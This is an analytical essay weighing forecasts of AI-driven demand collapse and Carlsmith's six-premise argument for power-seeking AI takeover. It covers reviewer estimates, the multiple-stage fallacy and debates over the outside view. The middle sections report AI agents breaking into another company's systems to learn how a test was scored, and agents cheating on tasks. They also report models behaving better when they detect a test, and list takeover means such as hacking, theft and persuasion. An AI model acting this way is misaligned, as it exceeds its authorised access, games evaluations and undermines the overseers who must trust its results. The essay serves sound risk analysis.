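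Counts of AI layoffs can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors like the explanation. But layoff counts also miss the jobs lost when companies stop hiring graduates. The same paper cites a decline of up to 16% in early-career employment in jobs exposed to AI, and a 14% fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 find work. Weak hiring in general may explain part of these declines.

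In September Fortune put labour's share of income at 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, with profit margins at a record high. This looks like the third link, but Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said the productivity gains behind it largely came before the AI boom. He also said real pay was flat or slightly falling after oil prices drove inflation in the spring and summer. The 52.8% is not directly comparable with the scenario's 56% and 46%, because statisticians measure labour's share in several ways.

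Record profit margins also count against the layoff trap for now. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would distinguish their theory from others, and neither has appeared across the economy.

### What June 2028 could show

On the five questions from the earlier cases, the essay is stronger than Wiener or Leontief about new work but weaker about money. It gives a reason why new jobs would not help displaced workers, which most forecasters of mass unemployment never did. That reason is persuasive for office work, but much less so for nursing or construction within two years.

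Informed critics doubt the fourth step most, and the essay offers no test of it. The essay traces the lost wages to the owners of computing power but mostly leaves out what happens to the money after that. Its data-centre figures show those owners spending heavily.

Citrini Research assumed that governments would respond slowly, and there is some evidence for this. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* found six bills on the subject in the year to March 2026, and one of their two main priorities was to collect better data. In July, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) were still working through long-term scenarios in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* But Congress approved payments to most American households within weeks of the pandemic's arrival in 2020. A sudden collapse would probably get a faster response than gradual pressure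 on wages.

The essay gives many figures and dates, but such details did not distinguish good arguments from bad ones in the past. The most important number is how fast AI displaces workers, which is also one of the least certain. If the same layoffs were spread over fifteen years, many of the workers would retire or retrain, lenders could adjust, and the financial crisis would probably not happen.

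| Link | Main critics | What would support it by June 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines do the work for less | Citadel Securities | Companies cut office staff and keep up their output | Computing costs make staff cheaper again |
| 2. Displaced workers find no comparable work | Albrecht | Most of them still earn far less a year later | Most regain their old pay |
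| 3. Total wages fall | Few deny that it could happen | Total real wages drop below their 2026 level | They keep growing, even if labour's share falls |
| 4. Owners neither spend nor invest the gain | Albrecht, Cowen, Citadel Securities | Profits stay high while investment and owners' spending fall | Owners' spending and investment make up for lost wages |
| 5. Lower prices do not make up for lost wages | Albrecht, Cowen, Krugman | Prices and sales volumes fall together, and defaults rise | Households spend their savings on other things |
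| 6. Policy does not restore spending | Smith, Cowen, Citadel Securities | Spending stays low after rate cuts and large payments | Spending recovers soon after governments act |

Unemployment of 10% in June 2028 would not by itself show that the memo was right. The United States reached that level in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI. A bust in AI investment could also cause a severe recession, with data-centre builders out of work and lenders in trouble. Demand would then have fallen because companies had stopped spending on AI, which they never do in the memo. Many people would still say that the memo had come true, just as they blamed machines in 1932.

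## The chain of premises behind AI takeover risk

In Citrini Research's memo, AI systems cause harm by doing what their owners ask very well. A different stepwise argument concerns systems that stop doing what people want. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides this argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, multiplied these probabilities to estimate a chance of about 5% that AI would permanently take power from humanity by 2070.

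### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they could do with more power over people and the world. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

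Such a system could seek power as a means to some other goal. A system told to raise a factory's output over ten years will probably do better if it controls more money and computers, and if nobody switches it off. Many other goals would also give a capable planner a reason to seek power. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. It is why Carlsmith thinks losing control of an AI would be worse than an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but an AI could also work against the people trying to regain control of it.

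Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
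| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

On the third premise, Carlsmith worried that developers select systems for how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals. A system could also pretend to be safer than it is. But he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, and he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage of that size would fall far short of ending human control.

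He was unsure of these numbers. Low values for the premises gave a total of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. His own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also said he suspected that visions of the future like this usually turn out wrong, and noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

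Some philosophers reject the reasoning about power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis establishes a version strong enough for the takeover argument. That argument requires a system to be disposed to pursue power on a scale that threatens everyone, not just that power would be useful to it.

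### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the report, and Carlsmith collected their comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which he later expanded. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, added the views of 21 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. The table shows the superforecasters' medians and some of the individual reviews.

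| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
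| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The highest overall figure, at least 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. It was nearly four million times the lowest. A range that wide means the report did little to bring its readers to agreement, but it did show that they disagreed mostly about the third and fifth premises. Few doubted that companies would have strong reasons to build such systems.

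The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Together their medians give a 42% chance that all three hold, twice his figure. They ended up with a lower total because they thought people would probably contain the damage, and were less sure that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. (Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, but medians from a group need not multiply to the group's median total.)

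Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, attributed much of his disagreement with Carlsmith to his expectation that dangerous abilities would appear suddenly. He argued that an AI that understands 90% of what it needs to know to design microscopic machines doesn't get machines with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and that engineers needed years to build ones that could cross the Atlantic. If AI abilities grow that gradually, people will see dangerous behaviour while they can still stop it, but if Soares is right, they may get very little warning.

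### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 has tested

Recent evidence is most relevant to the first premise, which is now close to settled. The premise requires AI to outperform the best humans at only some important tasks, and AI already does. In November 2026, for example, the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Claude had found with a mathematician's guidance. Agents can also plan and carry out software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. There is less evidence of strategic awareness. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported in October 2026 that one model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions in training would shape later models.

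The second premise looks equally strong. Carlsmith doubted it mainly because collections of narrow tools might handle most tasks, so that nobody would need general planners. Instead, AI companies sell general-purpose agents to the public and use them to write most of their own code.

If both premises are certain and Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, his total rises from 5% to about 10%. The change is bigger for some sceptics. The philosopher David Wallace gave the first premise only a 10% chance, so his total would rise from about 2% to 21%. Thorstad's estimate would hardly change, because his doubts were about other steps.

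Leaving the later figures unchanged is probably too generous, though. One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope about the third premise was that researchers would have up to fifty years to make progress, and most of that time would have to come before the systems arrived.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test had broken into another company's systems. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model acted against a real software project, although when asked separately it often described doing so as harmful. The safety company Gray Swan reported in December that agents cheated on its tasks in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model.

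Most of this behaviour falls well short of seeking power over people. The break-in resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, since the agents gained unauthorised access to help them achieve something else. But their aim was narrow and short-term, and Carlsmith's argument depends on systems pursuing power on a much larger scale.

The best model's low cheating rate suggests that greater ability does not inevitably lead to misbehaviour. Anthropic found in May that training older models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. In December, however, its researchers wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly". The premise compares the difficulty of building safe systems with the difficulty of building unsafe ones that look safe, and nobody has measured this.

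Better test results may not settle the matter either. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) broke Carlsmith's premises into narrower claims and added a precondition, that some systems will be able to distinguish training from use. The UK institute found that newer models attacked less in its scenario, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, its results are little reassurance about how it will behave elsewhere.

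No AI system has come near causing $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, so the fourth premise remains untested at full scale. Carlsmith expected smaller failures first and thought people might respond to them in time. The July break-in is such a failure. OpenAI, the AI system's developer, called it a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though it said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

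The fifth premise is untested, and a full test would require the disaster to happen. METR judged in October that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. This judgment offers some reassurance about 2026 but very little about later systems. The sixth premise is mostly a question of values. Losing power might not be a catastrophe if the systems that replaced human control went on to create a good future, but no experiment on today's models can show whether they would.

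### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers worried that Carlsmith's method had made the risk look too small. The best-known example of this error comes from politics.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's calculation, which assumed a 50% chance at each stage and multiplied the six together to get about 2%.

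By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%. He won the nomination, but a single upset can't refute a 2% forecast, because unlikely things happen. The market price is better evidence of a mistake, since it shows how wrong the 50% figures looked by then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used the case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to illustrate how splitting an outcome into stages can make it look too unlikely. He traced the error to three sources, which affect Carlsmith's estimate to different degrees.

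Some stages may not be necessary. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so Silver's last stage never took place. Similarly, somebody might build a dangerous AI out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith acknowledged such routes and called the product of his probabilities a lower bound, but he thought they added only a percentage point or two.

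The necessary stages also differ between versions of the argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the case for worrying about misaligned AI with a stage in which AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses people. Carlsmith's version doesn't require this stage, so proving that it won't happen would make his fifth premise less likely without refuting any of his premises.

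A second error is setting the conditional probabilities too low. If a jar holds jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, the chance that the first bean is blue is one in three. Once a blue bean is drawn, every other bean must be blue too, so the chance of drawing 100 blue beans is also one in three. Anyone who treats the draws as independent will multiply one-third by itself 100 times and get practically zero.

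Elections are less tidy than the jar, but their structure is somewhat similar. A candidate who survives four difficult stages probably has more support than the experts thought, and that support will help in the fifth. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, also pointed out that most of Silver's stages applied to everyone in the race. If each of the 17 candidates had a 2% chance, their chances would add up to 34%, when they should add up to 100% because somebody had to win. So 50% a stage can't be a sensible default, though 2% could still have been right for Trump.

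People can know that they should condition on the earlier stages and still adjust too little. Suppose we learn that safe AI was very hard to build, that companies deployed unsafe systems anyway, and that those systems did more than $1 trillion of damage. People in that world would have ignored or mishandled a series of warnings. It takes some effort to imagine such a world properly before estimating whether it would recover.

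The reviewers' answers offer slight evidence that shared assumptions affect the whole chain. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six premises, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher probability too. If each pair were an independent coin toss, at least 13 would come out this way only about 0.4% of the time. But the pairs aren't independent, because they all come from the same dozen or so people. Soares gave combined figures for several premises, and the calculation split them evenly, which makes his answers look more consistent than they may have been. The pattern is also very weak evidence of the fallacy, because it concerns differences between reviewers and can't show that any one of them failed to adjust for the earlier premises.

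The remaining source of error is a reluctance to use extreme probabilities. Suppose an event really has a 90% chance, and a sceptic splits it into 24 stages. Giving each stage 95% sounds confident, but the product is only 29%. Each stage would need about 99.6% to get back to 90%, and few people would be willing to give all 24 stages a number that high. Yudkowsky warned that readers who have learned about overconfidence are especially easy to mislead this way, and that a motivated sceptic can always add more stages.

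Carlsmith's argument has only six premises, which limits the error from multiplying their probabilities. He checked the result with a three-premise version, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. He recognised that this was a weak check, because he had spent a long time thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make the two versions agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, dealt with the problem by not relying on the product. His six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

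Silver initially treated Trump much like earlier short-lived candidates such as Herman Cain, as Morris (2016) reported in Fortune. He later accepted that his figure had been too low, writing in a post-mortem quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Raising the probability of each of his six stages from 50% to 70% gives an overall probability of 12%.

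### Why multiplying can still be right

The multiplication rule still holds, but Yudkowsky advised against the whole style of reasoning. Some of his readers objected that calling it a fallacy let people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

One of his own examples shows the danger. He called an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional, as he had stated in a footnote, and that he knew of no other route to revival that seemed likely enough to matter. He was also not a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had been high enough.

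Kaufman admitted that an earlier version included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, an example of the reluctance to use extreme numbers. Someone else pointed out the mistake, which would have been hard to do if Kaufman had published only a total. He also noted that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who pass each step, such as visiting a website and then placing an order, with fairly good results. But a business can measure those shares from thousands of past customers. Nobody has a similar record for AI takeovers, so the comparison supports multiplying the probabilities more than it supports the probabilities themselves.

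Leaving a claim whole also has drawbacks. Someone who says only that AI has "a 5% chance" of taking over is still making assumptions about when powerful systems will arrive and whether people will respond to early failures. Carlsmith warned that using very few premises can hide how many things must be true for an argument to hold. Splitting the claim showed his reviewers that they agreed about incentives and disagreed about containment, which a single number would not have revealed.

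### The same mistake with "or"

An estimate can go wrong in the opposite direction when any one of several events would be enough to cause a disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes conjunctive models, such as Carlsmith's, in which a disaster requires several conditions together, from disjunctive models, such as Soares's, in which any one of several conditions can cause it. In a disjunctive model, disaster is therefore at least as likely as the most likely condition.

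Suppose a pessimist lists ten independent ways of losing control of AI and gives each a modest-sounding 10% probability. The chance that at least one happens is 65%. If the true figure for each were 2%, the total would be 18%. In this kind of argument, reluctance to assign low probabilities makes the disaster look more likely. A motivated pessimist can also raise the total by adding routes, much as a motivated sceptic can make the disaster look less likely by adding stages. People who argue this way rarely calculate the total. They tend to say that there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the reader to estimate it, which makes the error harder to catch.

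Most real risks combine the two structures. Soares thought it more natural to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. That is reasonable, since survival may require both a technical solution and sensible decisions by everyone who could build a dangerous system. But such a list doesn't settle how likely survival is, because a long list of requirements can make any outcome look unlikely, whether survival or disaster.

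### The dispute over a five-stage estimate

These points came up again in a 2026 exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. He gave a 10% chance that nobody would ever build AI capable of this. If someone did, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training would make it safe, the same chance that better methods would succeed if ordinary training did not, a 60% chance that people would shut it down after a near miss, and a 20% chance that it would be unable to defeat humanity anyway.

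For a catastrophe, all five safeguards have to fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He had assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, and he thought his stages were less closely connected than Silver's. He also considered a 2.6% risk appallingly high and wanted the world to do much more about it.

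Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying the numbers are conditional doesn't make them so. He objected especially to the blogger's suggestion that taking the outside view on each step leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. He argued that judging one step in a chain by a vague sense of what is normal invites the fallacy. In his example, someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for any one year. That implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. Harms is very worried about AI, but his example exaggerates the danger, which shows that the mistake can favour either side.

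He also thought the five stages left out other routes to disaster. For instance, people might misuse an AI that did what they asked, or gradually hand over control to keep up with competitors. This criticism is fair if 2.6% is an estimate of all the risk from AI, but weaker if it is an estimate of the risk from misalignment alone. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the risk from misuse separately, at 8%.

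The two 70% figures are harder to defend. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, one likely reason is that the problem is harder than people expected, which should lower the chance that better methods will solve it in time. Suppose that chance falls from 70% to 40%, and the chance of a successful shutdown falls from 60% to 40%. The total rises to 7.8%, three times the original estimate. These replacement figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the total depends on the connections between stages. Bentham's Bulldog's method is useful here because giving a separate number for each of the five stages lets readers see which ones to change.

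### The takeover argument and the five questions

Carlsmith examines what could prevent an AI takeover more thoroughly than most people who warned that machines would destroy demand examined what could prevent that. He considers narrower tools, better training, laws, market pressure and international agreements, and explains how each might fail. But Jevons was just as thorough about substitutes for coal, and AI safety methods could improve as unexpectedly as oil and hydroelectric power did.

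The argument for AI takeover risk most resembles the demand argument in that both have their best evidence for steps that few people dispute. For AI, those steps concern capability and incentives, where further proof now adds little. Informed critics mostly dispute whether developers can make the systems safe and whether people could contain a serious failure. There is at least partial evidence on the safety question, which is more than Wiener had for his claim about displaced workers.

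Both arguments also depend on how people respond. In the demand argument, a government that acts late can still restore spending, as several did in the 1930s. Carlsmith's fifth premise describes a permanent loss of power, so a late response would not help. People therefore have to respond to smaller failures, since they may not be able to learn from a disaster afterward. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the popular objection that people would have opportunities to step in before a catastrophe, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The events of 2026 show that some such opportunities exist, but not that governments and companies will use them well.

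The closest equivalent to the question of who receives the lost income is how an AI system would get from wanting power to having it. Carlsmith lists possible means, including hacking, earning or stealing money, renting computers, persuading people, and controlling weapons or automated factories. He also notes obstacles, such as the billions of dollars a chip factory costs and the difficulty of hiding large projects. His account is more complete than most demand-collapse writers' accounts of what owners do with their profits, but it too has few figures. An accounting rule worked against those writers, since money that workers lose has to go to somebody, who may spend it, but no similar rule returns control to people once they have lost it.

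The risk estimate depends heavily on the probability given to the third premise. Replacing Carlsmith's 40% with Garfinkel's 15%, and leaving the other five figures unchanged, lowers the total from 5% to 1.9%, or about one in fifty. Using Thorstad's 0.1% lowers it to about one in 8,000. Carlsmith's conclusion that the risk is "disturbingly substantive" still holds after the first change but probably not after the second.

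## How much weight the record of failure deserves

Someone who finds no clear mistake in the argument about AI and consumer spending, or in the one about AI takeover, still has to decide how much earlier failed predictions should count against it. Forecasters call judging a case by how similar cases turned out the "outside view", and judging it by its own details the "inside view". Some writers would let the outside view settle the matter, others would nearly ignore it, and a few have tried to work out how much it should lower confidence in the argument.

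### The case for trusting the record

Tyler Cowen took the most sweeping position, in his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He thought nobody could foresee the results of AI, just as nobody in the early days of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of what would follow. He wrote that it distressed him to read of people arguing themselves into treating AI as a threat to human existence.

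Cowen also thought that the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become, whatever the real danger is. He argued that destruction is easier to describe than a good future, which depends on countless things fitting together in ways that are hard to set out in advance. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He still supported research on making AI safe, and had funded some of it.

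The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) makes the same kind of case about jobs, with much more evidence. It argues that new technology has never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. According to the economist Robert Gordon, output per person in the world's leading economy has not grown by more than about 2.5% a year at any time since 1300. Britain used about 160,000 horsepower in 1830, roughly what 1,000 modern cars produce. Workers in mid-20th-century America at times moved between industries and occupations at more than twice today's rate, and many people remember the period as a time of rising wages.

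This argument is better than a list of failed prophecies because it explains the failures, and people can check whether the explanation still holds. The Economist named the signs to watch for: output per person growing faster than 2.5% a year, a jump in profits, weak real wages and heavy job losses across many industries. It also conceded that something unprecedented could still happen. Its leading article that day, *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), urged governments to create a safety net. Gordon's ceiling is based on centuries in which people did the inventing and building, so it may not hold if machines take over that work too.

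Scott Alexander answered Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, not knowing what it would do wouldn't reassure anyone. Listing 99 harmless things the aliens might want wouldn't reduce the danger to 1% either, because there is no reason to think all the possibilities are equally likely.

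A bigger problem for Cowen is that he expected the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of long-range judgement he said nobody could make. Being unable to predict the long run also doesn't make everything unpredictable. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* points out that engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

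Alexander's alternative has a weakness too. He says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But if the question has three possible answers instead of two, the same reasoning gives each a third. His objection to Cowen's long list of possibilities also applies to his own alternative.

### The case for setting it aside

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander is just as impatient with what he calls the "coffeepocalypse" argument, which dismisses fears about AI because earlier generations worried needlessly about coffee. One false alarm shows only that worries can be wrong, which everybody already knew. People also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol until both had done enormous harm. False alarms would be a useful guide only if somebody showed that they are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has done this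 or could.

Alexander adds that how people find their examples matters. An advocate who looks for failed warnings will always find some, so finding them is hardly evidence. A warning drawn at random from all past warnings would be slightly better evidence. Even the coffee example is a poor one, since kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander says that meetings there did contribute to revolutions in England and France.

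Alexander's objection justifies dismissing the coffee scare, but it does much less to weaken the record of failed predictions about machines and demand. Sismondi, the Ad Hoc Committee and Leontief argued about the same steps in the same kind of economy as Citrini Research, so their failures are more relevant to its argument than an unrelated scare is. The takeover argument has fewer close predecessors whose predicted dates have passed, so Alexander's objection applies more strongly to it.

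Another reason to set the record aside is that AI may break the pattern that produced it. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that economists learned their instincts from a world in which people were labour and machines were capital. He is writing about future systems that could start and run companies, do research, learn new skills and operate robots. Such a system would be a machine but would behave in the economy more like an extra person.

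Byrnes builds on two standard lessons of economics. First, the amount of work is not fixed, so adding workers need not lower wages for long. Second, products usually get cheaper to make as an industry makes more of them. If both held for AI, there would still be profitable work for each additional system, while the cost of producing another kept falling. Producers would then have no reason to stop making more, and growth would accelerate instead of settling down. Byrnes compares this to the growth of humanity from a few thousand ancestors to eight billion people.

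Economists usually say that there will always be more work to do. Byrnes agrees, but expects AI to do it. That is a serious reason to doubt that the second link, about displaced workers finding comparable work, will keep failing as it has before. It doesn't support the fourth link, about owners neither spending nor investing, because the economy he describes has enough of both. One reader asked how AI could be a final consumer. Byrnes replied that an economy survives well when rich people buy rockets instead of films, and that AI systems could likewise spend money on ambitious projects their makers had given them. The reader answered that if all the big listed companies put their money into rockets without expecting a profit, people would call the result a collapse. So even this dispute depends on what investors expect.

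Byrnes also complains that economics courses teach people to think about trade and forget about conquest. A strong enough group may gain more by taking what others have than by trading, and two centuries of employment figures are not evidence for or against that possibility.

Another reader defended the economists, saying that their scepticism towards grand claims is generally healthy and makes them right more often. Rifkin also thought his case was different, because he believed machines were entering farms, factories and services all at once. Nearly every forecaster of mass unemployment had such a reason, so claims that this time is different also have a poor record. Byrnes's reason is better than most because, like Citrini's, it explains why new kinds of work would go to machines as well. But it depends on AI that can do nearly everything, and applies much less to AI that can do only most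 things.

### Discounting without dismissing

Alexander described a more cautious attitude in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped switching sides after reading other eccentric historians, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in that field and decided to trust professors of archaeology.

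Anyone who reads Sismondi, Wiener and Rifkin in turn can have the same experience, although their theories are more alike than opposed. A reader who finds all three convincing has learned something about how easy it is to be persuaded by such arguments.

But a person who is never persuaded by arguments cannot correct an error that everyone around them shares. Alexander admits this. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he is glad that a few people take strange arguments seriously, since only they will notice when something basic is wrong. Never being persuaded by arguments also works badly when experts are divided, as they are about AI, because the reader then has no settled opinion to rely on.

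Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to limit an argument's influence without ignoring it. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) contrasts two ways of making a decision. Sequence thinking makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking looks at the decision from several angles and limits how much each can count according to how robust it is, meaning roughly how well its conclusion would survive more information and better analysis.

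Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people settle in space. A sequence thinker estimates the value of each per dollar, then marks the estimates down for uncertainty. In the example, this cuts the vaccination estimate to a quarter of its original size and the space estimate to one eight-thousandth. Space research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination estimate, which it easily could be, because the number of future people is a guess. A cluster thinker treats that calculation as one point in favour of space research and weighs it against several points for the vaccination charity, including expert opinion, a better organisation and the track record of similar charities.

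Karnofsky also worried that a chain of conditions can easily hide one that is very unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson had listed ten conditions under which signing up for cryonics would make sense, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. At 65% each, the combined probability is 1.3%. If the true probability of one condition were one in 100,000, the combined probability would fall to about one in five million. Overlooking a condition could distort the estimate just as much. Estimates of disaster can also be too low, though, because a forecaster may overlook other ways the disaster could happen.

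Limiting the weight given to strange arguments risks discounting correct ones. In early 1974, Molina and Rowland's claim that spray cans were destroying part of the upper atmosphere sounded very strange. Karnofsky answered that he would change his mind if people reduced the uncertainty in an argument, but not merely because nobody had found a flaw in it. Laboratory measurements of chlorine could reduce the uncertainty in Molina and Rowland's argument, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for whether humans could contain a rogue AI.

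Holden Karnofsky still preferred sequence thinking, which reasons in steps, for discussion and discovery, and cluster thinking for choosing what to do. He observed in a GiveWell post that sequence thinkers often start out naive about a subject but eventually understand it more deeply, whereas cluster thinkers begin with sensible views and improve less. Cluster thinking doesn't turn a speculative probability into a low one, so somebody could decline to reorganise their life around AI takeover without firmly believing it was unlikely.

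### Who stays to the end of a long argument

The opinions of people who have studied an argument closely can mislead a newcomer. The economist Philip Trammell explained why in a passage quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). People who find the opening unconvincing usually leave, while those who find it plausible stay for the next part. This repeats with each part, until almost everyone who knows the whole argument believes it.

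Suppose 1,000 people start on an argument with six stages, and at each stage 80% of those still listening are convinced and the rest leave. After the first stage 800 remain, and after the fifth 328. Of these, 262 accept the last stage. So 80% of the people who heard the whole argument accept it, compared with 26% of those who started. Each of the 738 sceptics also appears to be in a small minority, because four out of five people who considered the stage that sceptic rejected found it convincing.

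This calculation does not depend on whether the argument is true. Believers can truthfully report that most well-informed people agree with them, and that they can answer every critic to most people's satisfaction. A commenter on the post added that a weak opening can even help a movement by driving away the people most likely to find fault with the rest, much as an implausible email helps a swindler find gullible victims.

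Another commenter, Raemon, replied that the quality of the criticism is still evidence. He had come to believe in AI risk over about four years, partly by reading critics and finding that they missed the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for an argument, but thought the selection effect limited how much anyone could learn from arguments at all. A similar effect exists among sceptics, since people who reject an argument early tend to talk to others who did the same and may never hear a good version of it.

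### How much a convincing argument should move us

Bayes' theorem gives a way to measure what a convincing argument adds. Start with the odds of a collapse before hearing the argument, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(convincing argument appears, given that a collapse is coming) ÷ P(convincing argument appears, given that none is coming)

Suppose the chance of a collapse in demand over some period is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If a collapse were coming, somebody would almost certainly make a convincing case for it, say with 95% probability. If such cases also appeared in 10% of periods without a collapse, they would be 9.5 times as likely when a collapse was coming, and seeing one would raise the probability of collapse from 5% to 33%. But if they appeared in 80% of those periods, they would be only about 1.2 times as likely, and the probability would rise to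 just 5.9%.

The history of the demand-collapse argument is much closer to the second case, though the fear did fade in the late nineteenth century. If convincing versions circulated in, say, 12 of 20 decades without a collapse, the ratio could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.7, even if such an argument preceded every collapse. Our 5% would then rise to at most 8%.

If convincing warnings are about as common before real collapses as at other times, a new one leaves the probability of collapse roughly where it was. People who cite the record of failed warnings often go further and treat a new warning as evidence of safety. That would require convincing warnings to be rarer before real collapses than at other times, and nothing suggests that they are.

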